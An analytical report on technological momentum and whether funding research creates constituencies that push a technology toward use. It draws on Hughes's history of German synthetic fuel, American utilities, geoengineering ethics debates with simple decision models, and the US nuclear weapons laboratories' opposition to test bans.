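# Technological momentum and research constituencies: does funding research push a technology toward use?

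## What technological momentum means and how research could create it

Technological momentum is the idea that a technical system becomes harder to redirect as it gathers capital, organisations and trained people. The historian Thomas Hughes introduced it in 1969 to help explain why a German chemical company agreed to make synthetic petrol for the Nazi government. He revised it over the next 25 years, mostly while writing about electric power.

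A government agency or foundation usually funds research on a risky technology to inform a later decision about deployment, which means using the technology for its intended purpose at full scale, as distinct from research, testing or building a prototype. Scientists find out whether the technology works and what harm it does, and someone then decides whether to deploy it. But the same money also pays for salaries, institutes and equipment. The people and organisations whose income, standing or survival depends on a line of research continuing form its research constituency, and they may come to prefer one decision over the other. If they can sway the decision, the funder has biased a decision it only meant to inform.

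Funders of solar geoengineering and AI safety research face this question now. Solar geoengineering proposals aim to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, mainly by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has deployed it, so critics and supporters of research are arguing about a future decision. AI safety research aims to find or reduce serious harms from advanced AI systems. It fits the mechanism less neatly because companies already sell these systems and employ many of the people who study their dangers.

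### Hughes's concept

Hughes changed his mind about what has momentum. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traced the idea through five of Hughes's works. In the 1969 article, a technology itself gathers momentum, which Hughes called "a compelling dynamic force". In *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification between 1880 and 1930, and in his later works, momentum belongs to a technological system, meaning the machines together with the management, finance and institutions that keep them running.

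Hughes took the comparison with physics fairly literally. Physical momentum is mass times velocity, and it has a direction. For Hughes, a system's mass consists of its machines, devices and structures, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. He added two things with no neat counterpart in physics: people whose professional skills fit that system in particular, and the businesses, government agencies, professional societies and universities that have grown up around the technical core. In a 1994 chapter, he listed the sources of momentum more plainly as acquired skill and knowledge, special-purpose machines and processes, very large physical structures, and bureaucracy. His example of a large structure was the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. Once built, he wrote, it attracted plans and projects that suited it.

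Technological momentum has no unit of measurement, which is a weakness of the concept. Shields tried to make it more precise with a "momentum profile", which records how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems, what its goals are, and what forces increase or reduce that momentum. In his trial profile of American air travel, he still describes the momentum as "large but relatively constant". If momentum can't be measured, it is easy to say that a surviving technology had it without explaining why the technology survived.

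Hughes offered the concept as a middle position between two older views. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Social construction holds that social groups settle which technologies succeed and what form they take. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review on The Frailest Thing of the book containing Hughes's 1994 chapter, calls his approach essentially temporal because it treats social construction as the best description of young systems and determinism as the best description of mature ones, which are harder to change.

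Hughes drew his evidence against plain determinism from comparing cities. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) reports that, with the same basic technology available, Chicago and Berlin ended up with a few large central power stations while London had a great many small ones, partly because the cities divided up their local government differently. In an interview from the 1980s, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave a cultural explanation for the British case, saying that the British valued their local councils and for many years protected them by refusing large interregional power systems.

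Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, group momentum with "path dependence" and "lock-in" as terms for the way large systems continue along a given path. Lock-in is more useful as a narrower term, for a state in which switching away from a technology has become very costly, even if a better option exists. Momentum comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of it well before anyone is locked in.

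### Hydrogenation in Germany

In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, the chemical combine IG Farben signed a contract to supply the German government with petrol made from coal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg based a conspiracy charge against Farben officials on that contract, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes argued that Farben's willingness to sign grew out of work unrelated to petrol some twenty years earlier. Shields reports that Hughes did not wish to refute the charge.

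That work was the synthesis of ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser and explosives. The chemical company BASF, later part of Farben, took up Fritz Haber's laboratory process for combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes how this process became an industry. One team tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments to find a cheap catalyst. Carl Bosch's engineers designed a steel vessel that could withstand hot compressed hydrogen, and scaled it up to 8 metres high and 8.5 tonnes. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913, and BASF finished a second at Leuna in April 1917. Before the war ended, the two plants could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

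When the war ended, BASF had two enormous plants and a staff who knew more about high-pressure chemistry than almost anyone else. The company could sell ammonia for peaceful purposes, but in Hughes's account this did not fully occupy the chemists and engineers, so they looked for new uses for the difficult technique they had mastered. Some of them had risen into management and regarded hydrogenation (adding hydrogen to another substance) as their own. Hughes identified two components of the momentum at this point, a drive to produce, which came from having plants that earned nothing when idle, and a drive to create, which came from the staff.

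BASF introduced synthetic methanol in 1923, according to its own chronology, *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*. It then turned to coal. Friedrich Bergius, an outsider, had patented a way to turn coal into liquid fuel with hydrogen in 1913, and by 1925 he had got it as far as a small factory. Stranges explains that Bergius had never investigated different catalysts and ran the whole conversion in a single step, so he got relatively little petrol, and its quality was poor. BASF had expertise in catalysts. In 1925 and 1926 it fixed these defects and took over commercial development, just as it was merging with other firms to form IG Farben. The first tank car of coal-based petrol left Leuna in 1927.

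The company also had commercial reasons to do this. Germany had plenty of coal and virtually no oil, and motor traffic was growing. Hughes acknowledged such reasons when he wrote that the company's decisions in the mid-1920s came from momentum "interacting with other factors, political and economic".

By late 1929 Leuna was making only 70,000 tonnes of petrol a year, which disappointed Farben's executives. Output reached 100,000 tonnes by 1931, but by then the Depression had ruined the market, leaving Farben with a large, specialised plant and too few customers. The new government wanted domestic fuel for rearmament, and Hughes thinks Farben signed in 1933 to make sure that Leuna survived. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163* puts output from coal and tar hydrogenation at 18 million tonnes between 1939 and 1945.

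A firm in Farben's position can keep going without committing the sunk-cost error, which is to let money or effort that is already spent and cannot be recovered affect the next decision. Suppose a tonne of petrol sells for *p*, costs *v* to make in an existing plant, and would cost a further *k* if someone first had to build the plant. A newcomer builds only if *p* is at least *v* + *k*, but an owner keeps running as long as *p* is at least *v*. When the price falls between the two, the existing plant keeps operating although it would not be worth building today. So part of what looks like momentum is a sound decision about assets already in place. The owner commits the sunk-cost error by carrying on with *p* below *v* because so much money has already gone in.

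How much does the case prove? Less than Hughes's 1969 article implied. It is one case, which he picked because the outcome needed explaining, and a simpler story fits most of the facts: a state preparing for war was willing to buy fuel, and a company with an underused fuel plant was willing to sell it. On that story the chemists' drive to create does no work in 1933, although it may well explain why the plant existed. One detail does favour Hughes over an explanation from ideology. In BASF's *Who we are*, the company records that Bosch, who led Farben until 1935, personally rejected the Nazis' racist policies and still opened the way to cooperation with them. (A company has its reasons for remembering a former head that way.)

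Research funders can learn more from the earlier turn to coal than from the contract, because by 1933 Leuna was a factory and no longer a research project. In 1925, a group of specialists with spare capacity took up someone else's half-finished invention because it suited their skills. The people who paid for ammonia research before the war had not set out to fund petrol production. A constituency can carry its skills and ambitions into a neighbouring technology that its original funder never considered.

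### How American utilities lost momentum

The closing paragraph of the 1969 article gives the impression of a company driven by a force it neither understood nor controlled, and the historian Eugene Ferguson took Hughes to be describing something close to determinism. Hughes later backed away from this view, writing in 1987 that systems do not become autonomous and ending his 1994 chapter with the remark that momentum "is not irresistible". The electricity industry, his main subject, supports this later view.

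Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* traces how American electric utilities rose over a long period and then lost control step by step. For most of a century, bigger turbines made power cheaper. One Chicago utility installed a 5-megawatt unit in 1905; by 1972 utilities were buying 1,300-megawatt units. The household price of a kilowatt-hour, in 2004 money, fell from 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970. Almost everyone near the industry gained from its growth. Bankers lent to it, manufacturers sold it equipment, and universities set up degree courses to staff it. Regulators, who might have slowed that growth, guaranteed the utilities a nearly certain income and enjoyed their association with an industry whose prices kept falling.

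The trouble started in the 1960s and 1970s, when the most efficient plants, at around 40 percent efficiency, turned out to be unreliable. The largest units suffered from distorted turbine blades and furnace faults, and managers went back to smaller, proven designs. When fuel prices jumped in 1973, the utilities had to ask for price rises, and their customers turned against them. In 1978 Congress passed a law with an obscure provision that encouraged small plants that use their waste heat. The provision unexpectedly showed that outsiders could make electricity as cheaply as the utilities did, which undermined the case for treating the utilities as natural monopolies. The share of American generating capacity controlled by companies other than utilities rose from 1.5 percent in 1992 to 34.7 percent in 2003.

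Hirsh and Sovacool found that as the old system declined, the financiers, equipment makers and universities that had supported the utilities found new opportunities with the newcomers. They had supported the utilities for the income, and they moved when income became available elsewhere. If the same is true of research constituencies, a constituency's strength depends a good deal on how easily its members could do something else.

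The reversal was also slow. About three decades passed between the first technical trouble and the state laws of the late 1990s that opened retail markets to competition. The reversal required a combination of technical failure, a price shock and new legislation. Hughes thought that changes of this size need "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". In *American Genesis* (1989) he listed some sharper setbacks, including the Three Mile Island accident for nuclear power and the Challenger explosion for crewed spaceflight.

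### From mature systems to early research

Nearly all of this concerns systems that already serve customers. Sovacool and colleagues list Hughes's phases in order: invention, transfer of the technology to new places, growth, and only then momentum, followed by a settled regional style. A research programme is at the start of this sequence. It has no power stations or customers, and usually no investors who would lose large sums if it stopped. According to Hughes, society can steer a technology most easily at this stage, so a funder could fairly find his account reassuring.

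The short essay *Momentum* draws a more cautious lesson from the same theory. Early choices matter most, including those that look minor at the time, because a large system is so hard to change later. Its example is the French car industry, which began more than a century ago with small numbers of luxury and racing cars and grew until roughly a fifth of the economy was tied to the automobile. The two readings are compatible, because an early choice can be easy to reverse and still have very large consequences if nobody reverses it. Hughes's theory does not settle whether the research stage itself makes reversal harder, which is what a funder needs to know.

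Applying Hughes's idea to research requires explaining why researchers would depend on one line of work. An institute with a single purpose has more reason to fight for its work than a chemist who can move to another problem next year. It also requires explaining how researchers could influence the people who decide, since an early programme cannot count on satisfied customers or worried bankers to speak up for it. Their influence would most likely come from expertise, because when few people understand a technology, governments have to ask the ones who work on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie brought Hughes's idea closer to these questions in his study of missile guidance.

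The way research is organised can also affect momentum. In the American Heritage interview, Hughes mentioned an inventor friend whose large corporate employer encouraged him to leave and then paid for him to set up his own workshop, so that the firm's habits would not stifle his ideas. The firm used this separation to protect new work from old momentum. A funder could use separation to limit the momentum of new work, by keeping the people who assess a technology apart from the people who would build it.

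Research can also make a technology more likely to be chosen when it has no constituency. If a technology needs research and then construction, finishing the research leaves only the construction to pay for. The technology then looks cheaper than a rival that nobody has studied, for the same reason that Leuna looked cheap to run once it had been built. Because this effect doesn't depend on lobbying, evidence for it doesn't show that researchers push for a technology's use.

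### The four steps from funding to use

The claim that funding research pushes a technology toward use through the people it supports breaks down into four steps:

1. Funding creates a constituency.
2. The constituency presses for the research to continue.
3. The constituency presses for the technology's use.
4. Its pressure changes the decision.

Together, these steps form one version of a slippery slope argument, in which an acceptable first step makes an unacceptable later one more likely. Each step can fail separately. As an illustration, if each of four steps followed from the one before in four cases out of five, the whole chain would run to the end in only about two cases out of five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Even a small push toward deployment may still be worth worrying about if deployment would be very harmful or hard to undo.

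The easiest step to check is whether funding creates a constituency. A study would count the jobs, institutes and budgets that depend on the line of research, and assess how well the people involved could manage without it. A large programme whose scientists each spend a tenth of their time on it may have a weaker constituency than a small dedicated laboratory.

Evidence of pressure to continue would include budget requests, testimony and lobbying against cuts. But researchers also ask for more money when the research is going well and deserves it. A constituency would count as evidence of momentum if it defended the work after independent reviewers had judged it not worth continuing, or if it found a new justification each time the old one lapsed.

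Pressure to deploy a technology is different from pressure to keep a programme going, though much of the argument about research funding conflates them. At Leuna they coincided, because a petrol plant can only keep going by selling petrol. But a research laboratory can survive on grants for decades without anyone using what it studies, and a decision to deploy might even hurt it by moving money to manufacturers and operators. Hughes's 1994 examples of high momentum include the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era missile-defence programme, which spent heavily on research while the space-based weapons at its centre never went into service. So evidence that researchers fight for their budgets does not show that they want the technology used. Showing that would require comparing their public positions on deployment with those of equally knowledgeable people who do not depend on the field.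 It would also require knowing what the researchers thought before they joined, since enthusiasts may be more likely to join.

Showing that the pressure changed the decision is hardest, because it requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Records of why officials decided as they did would help, as would similar cases with a weaker constituency or none. In the case of the Farben contract, crediting the chemists and their Leuna plant with Germany's synthetic petrol would require showing that a government set on rearmament, with coal but almost no oil, would have done without synthetic petrol if the plant had never existed. Hughes does not show that, and it seems unlikely. His case shows at most that the plant made the programme quicker to start and gave the company a strong reason to agree to the contract.

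## Arguments that research pushes toward use, and the replies

Philosophers and lawyers writing about solar geoengineering have made the most explicit case that research pushes a technology toward use. They began when there was very little geoengineering research to examine, so they relied mainly on general claims about culture and institutions. Their critics have mostly replied that deployment is not inevitable, which leaves open whether research makes it more likely.

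### The argument in Jamieson, Gardiner and Lin

In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), the philosopher Dale Jamieson proposed four conditions for deliberately changing the climate. The project must be feasible, its consequences must be reliably predictable, the result must be socially and economically better than the alternatives, and carrying it out must not seriously violate important ethical principles. He concluded that nobody should attempt it yet. He also concluded that research should continue, because intervention might one day be the lesser of two evils, but he called that conclusion "unenthusiastic" and explained why at the end of the article.

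He worried partly about money, since anything spent on studying climate intervention is unavailable for preventing climate change. He worried more that research often leads to development without anyone making a clear-headed decision that it should. He thought modern societies treat the fact that something can be done as a reason to do it, and dismiss opponents as Luddites. A research programme also often creates a community of researchers who act as an interest group for the technology they study. Because these researchers are the experts on it and frequently promise a great deal, decision-makers find their recommendations hard to resist. Society then considers the ethics of deployment only after it has committed itself.

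In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), Stephen Gardiner responded to Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wanted to treat research and deployment as separate questions. Under Cicerone's proposal, scientists would publish freely, which would weed out bad proposals, but would agree not to test or deploy anything in the meantime. Gardiner doubted that anyone could keep the two questions separate, because of "institutional momentum". He argued that big projects tend to get finished once started, partly because people like to justify their sunk costs and partly because starting a project usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. So the best time to stop a project may be before the money is spent and the institutions exist.

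In *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, the legal scholar Albert Lin (2016) argues that regulation neglects this worry. Most proposals for overseeing geoengineering research deal with the physical risks of one experiment at a time. If research does push the technology toward deployment, the push comes from the whole body of research, which Lin calls a systemic concern, and a panel reviewing a single balloon flight cannot detect it. As an example, he cites a British plan to spray 150 litres of water from a tethered balloon, which met strong opposition although it carried almost no physical risk.

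Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, sets out five premises drawn from these three writers:

- Jamieson's premise that our culture feels bound to develop whatever it can
- his premise that scientists generally want their projects to continue
- Gardiner's premise that people like to justify their sunk costs
- his premise that starting a project usually creates institutions with a mission to promote it
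- Lin's premise that even basic, safe research creates a "scientific lobbying constituency" for development and eventual deployment

Only the premises about mission-driven institutions and the scientific lobby involve anyone pressing for use. Scientists who want their projects to continue are pressing only for more research. Jamieson's wording was stronger than the list's, because he described researchers as promoting the technology's development. None of the five premises shows that the pressure changes a decision, but Jamieson explains how it could, since officials depend on the researchers for advice.

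The sunk-cost premise looks weak at the research stage. A government that has paid for some computer modelling has much less to justify than one that has half built a dam, though experiments on sunk costs are a better guide to how strong the temptation to continue is. The cultural premise is false as a strict law, since societies leave plenty of feasible things unbuilt. If it describes only a loose tendency, it is hard to test and would apply equally to an invention by an unfunded enthusiast working alone.

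The evidence behind the argument is thin. Jamieson described the interest-group effect as well documented in medicine and cited his own 1988 chapter on the artificial heart. Gardiner cited Jamieson for the tendency of big projects to get finished. Both may still be right, but their papers give a plausible mechanism and very little indication of how often it operates.

### Callies on whether the slope exists

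Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, argues against abandoning research into stratospheric aerosols, because it need not lead to deployment and deployment need not be wrong. He distinguishes two forms of the slippery slope argument, which both start from the premise that research will lead to deployment. The modest form adds that we have serious moral reasons not to deploy. Callies agrees that we do, but he points out that it doesn't follow that we should abandon the research, because there may be weightier reasons in favour of deployment. The decisive form adds that the reasons against deployment outweigh everything in its favour. Callies accepts that if both premises of the decisive form were true, we ought not to do the research, but he doubts both.

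One reply to the claim that research leads to deployment is that drugs and nuclear weapons are counterexamples. Only about one compound in nine makes it from research to development in the pharmaceutical industry, and some fail because regulators judge them unsafe. South Africa built a working nuclear bomb after a couple of decades of research and then dismantled it.

These examples show that deployment is not inevitable, but not that research leaves the chance of deployment unchanged. Hardly anyone would take a drug that nobody had researched, so a success rate of one in nine is compatible with research having raised the chance of use from almost nothing. Drug companies also work under regulators with the power to stop them, while geoengineering research, as Callies himself complains, had no such regulator in 2019. South Africa is better evidence, because the state abandoned a finished technology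 after paying for it. It is a slightly awkward example of non-deployment, though, since nuclear weapons arguably deter just by existing.

His other reason concerns the ethics of deployment. Callies thinks it would be wrong to deploy aerosols now, when so little is known about their effects and the damage from climate change has only begun. But to rule out deployment forever, we would have to know how it compares with the alternatives in circumstances that nobody can yet describe. The case against the technology depends on its effects, except for objections to something intrinsic in it, such as a claim that it is incompatible with democracy. More research may be the only way to learn what those effects are.

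This argument works well against people already certain that deployment would be wrong. It works less well against someone who thinks that the research programme will distort the answer or that officials will ignore the answer. Gardiner had raised this difficulty in a note about scientists who were confident that no good geoengineering proposal existed and supported research to expose this. He wrote that they were assuming further science could overcome the political forces in favour of geoengineering when existing science had not.

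Callies does want safeguards. He suggests a stage-gate system, in which a regulator must approve each move from laboratory to field trial to small-scale deployment. He also likes a proposal for a "blue team" to work out the best way to deploy the technology and a "red team" to look for problems with the blue team's work. Most of all, he wants the public to have an official voice, as a check on insiders who might fail to stop research when they should. Jamieson had also asked for ethical review at every stage, noting that the Human Genome Project spent four to six percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies. The National Academies' *Climate Intervention* (2015) acknowledged that lock-in between research and deployment was an important issue, but left it to a future strategy for governing research. *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology,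 argued that governments should charter the research institutions.

So Callies and Jamieson disagree less than their arguments suggest. Both would allow supervised research, and they differ mainly in how much they trust the supervision to work once a field of specialists has developed.

### Andow's precautionary version

Andow thinks Callies has refuted a claim nobody needs to make. Jamieson did write that technologies often seem to develop a life of their own that leads "inexorably" to their deployment, but Andow finds this hard to take seriously as a literal claim. On Andow's more charitable reading, the worry is that institutional momentum would make the eventual decision insensitive, or not sensitive enough, to moral objections to deployment. If so, people would be wrong to hope that research will allow a future government to weigh those objections properly.

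He reconstructs the argument like this:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated programme of geoengineering research will generate momentum that makes the path to deployment too insensitive to moral objections, with catastrophic results.
2. The right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which can include not doing the thing that poses the threat.
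3. So we should take precautions, which include not starting such a programme unless effective regulation can limit the momentum.

Andow arrives at this through a puzzle from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette. If Frank drops a Ming vase and it breaks, we say that he broke it, not that he took the first step on a slippery slope toward a broken vase. Likewise, if someone sets off an avalanche with explosives on a month-long timer, the explosion is not a first step. LaFollette suspects that people talk about slopes when their causal argument isn't good enough to state plainly. Andow replies that they may instead have a considered, precautionary view about what to do when they can't predict the outcome.

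Andow reads the argument as precautionary, so the evidence needs to show only a credible risk. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, reported low agreement about whether research would create a slippery slope toward deployment. Andow objects that the panel assessed the wrong thing, because experts can disagree a great deal about whether something will happen while agreeing that it might.

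The argument in this form survives Callies's objections, but a lot now depends on what counts as a "credible" threat. If any coherent story about institutions is enough, the precautionary argument would count against research on almost any powerful technology. If there must be evidence that constituencies have swayed decisions, the dispute is again about the historical record. Andow does not choose between these standards, and he says he is defending neither the precautionary principle nor the claim that geoengineering research poses a credible threat. He adds that the answer will depend a lot on what kind of research people have in mind.

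Refusing to do research also carries risks. Winsberg (2020), in *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies*, objects that with climate change there is now harm in every direction, so any policy requires weighing one harm against another. *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, says extreme precaution is justified only when an activity poses a significant risk of severe harm, the risk can't be reduced without stopping the activity, and we are highly confident that the alternative is acceptable. According to the post, solar geoengineering research meets none of these conditions. If scientists stop, some government may still deploy aerosols in a crisis, and it would know less about how to limit the damage.

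The post also says that opponents have put researchers in a double bind, because the only way to learn how likely these harms are is to do the research that supposedly causes them. That may be true of changes in rainfall, but it is not true of institutional momentum, which historians can study without any release of sulphate into the stratosphere by looking at how research constituencies have behaved around other technologies.

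Even so, Legal Planet is right to ask, about Andow's argument, how much research would increase the likelihood of misuse. Showing that research could end in reckless deployment does not show that stopping the research would make such deployment less likely.

### Routes that need a constituency and routes that do not

Research might make deployment more likely in several ways. The table sorts the routes these writers propose by whether they need a research constituency.

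| How research could lead to use | Who proposes it | Does it need a research constituency? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers recommend the technology and lobby for it | Jamieson, Lin | Yes |
| An institution set up for the project promotes it | Gardiner | Yes |
| Politicians, agencies and firms become invested in it | Lin | Only if they depend on the research |
| Officials carry on to justify earlier spending | Gardiner | No |
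| Experience makes the technology cheaper or better | Lin | No |
| A third party uses the published results | Gardiner | No |
| People come to see the technology as a normal option | Legal Planet, reporting critics | No |
| The culture builds whatever it can | Jamieson | No |

Lin's economic mechanisms are learning effects and economies of scale. A technology gets cheaper and better as people gain skill with it and produce more of it. These effects occur mostly after the technology is in use, whereas the saving from research someone has already paid for comes earlier.

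Third parties could use the results of research even if all the researchers opposed deployment. Gardiner asked what would stop a rogue scientist, engineer or government from using results that anyone can read in a journal. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann made the same point about small field trials in a 2025 letter, naming Musk, Trump and Putin as people who might use the technology (quoted in O'Loughlin and Visioni, *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*).

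O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that such criticism obscures the narrower purpose of some experiments, which is to fix specific weaknesses in climate models. For example, models simplify how aerosol particles form and grow, which leads to widely differing predictions. They distinguish such an experiment from a feasibility test, such as finding out how high a plane can carry its load. The distinction is useful because a feasibility test mainly helps someone who wants to deploy, while an experiment on particles could reveal that deployment would be harmful. But their reply does not address the point about third parties. Better knowledge of how particles behave would help anyone planning to spray them, whatever the scientists' purpose.

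Slippery slopes also differ from lock-in, although Lin uses "lock-in" broadly enough to cover the danger that research will settle the deployment decision in advance. In the narrower sense, lock-in concerns how hard it is to stop using a technology, while a slippery slope concerns how likely people are to start. Either can occur without the other, since people might drift into using a technology they could easily drop, or think very hard before adopting one that would be too hard to give up.

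Stratospheric aerosols could produce severe lock-in after deployment even without a constituency behind them. The particles fall out of the stratosphere quickly, so someone has to keep replacing them, and greenhouse gases may keep building up in the meantime. Winsberg cites an estimate that a sudden stop could lead to warming twenty times faster than today's. A government might therefore have to continue even if every scientist and contractor wanted to stop. This makes the initial decision to deploy more important, but it isn't evidence about whether research makes that decision more likely.

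These differences affect which safeguards would help. Separating assessors from builders or closing an institute on a fixed date could weaken a lobby, but neither would do much about falling costs or a foreign government reading the journals.

### When research reduces harmful use

A small calculation helps clarify what both sides would have to show. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

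Suppose a technology would do serious harm, but nobody knows this yet. If nobody researches it, someone uses it with probability *q*. If scientists do research it, they detect the harm with probability *s*. They then have a disqualifying finding, a research result that gives decision-makers sufficient reason not to use the technology. Decision-makers may not act on that reason, so someone still uses the technology with probability *c*. If scientists miss the harm, someone uses it with probability *u*. Assume that *u* is greater than *q*, because research that finds nothing wrong reassures people, makes the technology cheaper and creates supporters. Assume also that *q* is greater than *c*, because a disqualifying finding deters at least some people.

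With research, the chance of harmful use is

*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

This is smaller than *q* only if

*s* > (*u* − *q*) / (*u* − *c*).

With *u* = 0.40, *c* = 0.05 and a 0.30 chance of use without research, research reduces harmful use if scientists have a better than 0.29 chance of detecting the harm. If the chance of use without research is only 0.10, they need a better than 0.86 chance. A programme with a 0.60 chance of detecting harm brings the probability of harmful use to 0.19 in both cases (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.40), which is well below 0.30 but almost double 0.10.

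Research helps least where use was already unlikely, because there is little use to prevent. With *q* at 0.10, detecting the harm lowers the chance of use by only 0.05, while missing it raises the chance by 0.30. Scientists would have to detect the harm six times for every miss to keep research from raising the chance of use on average. With *q* at 0.30, a detection lowers the chance by 0.25 and a miss raises it by 0.10, so research can reduce the chance of use on average even if scientists miss the harm more often than they detect it.

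This makes Legal Planet's question more exact. People who think a desperate government would probably deploy aerosols regardless of what scientists do are assuming a high *q*, and they should find research fairly attractive. People who think nobody would try it without a research programme behind them are assuming a low *q*, and they have good reason to be wary even of competent research. The two groups could agree completely about how good the scientists are and how strong the lobby is, and still disagree about research. Much of the argument about geoengineering research may be about *q*, which is a forecast about governments.

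The two values for use after research, *u* and *c*, capture different effects of momentum. A constituency could raise *u* by promoting a technology that looks safe, but so could routes that need no constituency, so a high *u* is not evidence of lobbying. A constituency could also raise *c* by persuading officials to go ahead despite bad results, which is close to the insensitivity Andow describes. If *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.20 while *u* stays at 0.40 and *q* at 0.30, the detection rate needed to keep research from increasing harmful use rises from 0.29 to 0.50. If *q* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.20, research increases harmful use even if scientists always detect the harm.

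Different safeguards would affect different parts of the condition. A red team might raise *s* by looking harder for problems. A regulator who can halt the work at each stage might lower *c*. Neither would necessarily lower *u*, because a missed harm would still lead to reassurance and cost savings.

The model assumes the technology is harmful, which a funder usually doesn't know, so it leaves out the benefit of using a safe one. If the technology turned out to be safe, research that made people more willing to use it would be a gain. The model also counts every harmful deployment as equally bad, although an informed government might do less damage than an ignorant one.

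### Good's theorem and its exceptions

Winsberg starts from a formal result that does include the benefits. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under ordinary conditions of decision theory, free information can never lower a person's expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gets new evidence can choose the best action for each possible result, and at worst they do what they would have done anyway.

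The theorem shows why the condition on *s* does not determine whether research is worthwhile. In another invented example, a technology has an even chance of being harmful. Using it loses 10 units if it is harmful and gains 4 if it is safe. Without research, using it has an expected value of −3 (half of 4 minus half of 10), so a sensible government leaves it alone and gets zero. Suppose research detects harm nine times in ten when it exists and never gives a false alarm. The government then uses the technology unless scientists find harm, and its expected value rises to 1.5 (0.5 × 4 − 0.05 × 10).

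In this example, the chance of harmful use rises from zero to one in twenty, but the government was right to want the research, and no constituency pushed the government into anything. So harmful use becoming more likely after research is not enough to show that momentum was at work or that anyone made a mistake.

The calculation changes if officials don't act sensibly on the results. Suppose they go ahead in half of the cases in which scientists have found harm. Those deployments lower the expected value by 2.25 units, to −0.75, which is worse than doing no research. The break-even point is one case in three, so in this example Andow's phrase "not sufficiently sensitive" would mean going ahead more often than that.

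Good's theorem does not cover that situation, because the person deciding whether to support the research is not the person who will act on the results. Winsberg identifies two "unGoodian costs", which are ways information can have negative value even when it costs no money. Doing the research might cause harm, for example if the public sees scientists working on geoengineering and loses interest in cutting emissions. Or the people who act on the evidence might interpret it differently from the person evaluating the research. A funder who expects a future government to misread the results, or to hear about them only from enthusiasts, can rationally prefer that the research not be done.

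Jamieson's interest group fits the second case well. If officials rely on researchers who want the technology, those researchers could present a mixed result as an encouraging one. To look for this kind of bias, Winsberg draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued against research into a biological basis for inequalities between social groups. Kitcher thought a prejudiced society would seize on evidence for such a basis and dismiss evidence against it. Winsberg can think of no reason to expect people to treat evidence about stratospheric aerosols in the same one-sided way.

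Winsberg does take seriously an argument that resembles the low-*q* case. Research can hardly make someone more favourable to aerosols if they are already almost certain that aerosols could never be beneficial. But other people may misread the research, and nearly every misreading that matters to them will be toward deployment. Winsberg accepts that research is liable to be misread, but he doubts that anyone should be so certain to begin with. He thinks it may well be more likely than not that no political system could manage aerosol deployment, but he regards this as far from certain.

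Winsberg is more concerned about bias among those who pay for research. Among studies of low doses of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen, 90 percent of those with government funding found significant toxic effects, and none of those with industry funding did. Industry-funded scientists tended to choose rats that were less sensitive to oestrogen, which could produce the discrepancy without fraud. Toxicologists have since adopted standards for which animals to use. Winsberg thinks public support for geoengineering research would encourage similar standards, partly through projects in which many groups run their climate models on the same problem. He expects this to reduce bias more than the field's added legitimacy would increase it, but says he has no proof.

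That is a reasonable answer to the fear that oil companies will control the research. It answers Jamieson less completely, because his interest group is the researchers themselves, whoever pays them. Public money would bring in more scientists with no stake in selling fuel, and common standards would make it harder for any of them to choose a convenient method. But public money would also increase the number of people whose careers depend on the subject. Good's theorem cannot settle whether those people would go on to press for deployment or whether officials would listen, because these are questions of fact.

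## Nuclear weapons laboratories and the test ban

The American nuclear weapons laboratories are the best-documented case of a research constituency trying to change government policy. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts of American warheads, and Sandia, which has sites near both, designs the electronics. During the Cold War, the laboratories tested their designs by exploding them. A comprehensive test ban would have ended all nuclear test explosions, including those underground, and much of the laboratories' work depended on these tests. Several presidents wanted a ban, and leading weapons scientists took their objections to Eisenhower in 1957, to Carter in 1978 and to Clinton's energy secretary in 1993.

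### Clean bombs and hidden explosions

Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the physicists who had founded the Livermore laboratory five years earlier, met Eisenhower in 1957 to argue against a pause in testing. According to DeWitt (1983), in *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban*, they said that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret and that American scientists needed more tests to develop "clean" bombs, which would produce no fallout and could serve as tactical weapons in Europe. They expected to have these bombs within seven years, but the United States still had none when DeWitt wrote in 1983.

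Fallout from tests was one of the main reasons people wanted to stop testing, and Teller and Lawrence proposed to solve that problem with more tests. Their proposal did not prevail for long, since the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. Kennedy resumed American tests only after the Soviets broke the moratorium in 1961. The 1957 meeting is good evidence that laboratory leaders pressed for their work to continue, but weak evidence that they changed a decision.

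Their warning about cheating lasted longer. Laboratory studies suggested that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. One study claimed that a 300-kiloton bomb might register on distant instruments as a one-kiloton bomb. Other people worried about tests in space, even on the far side of the Sun. In 1963 the two sides settled for a treaty that let them keep testing underground.

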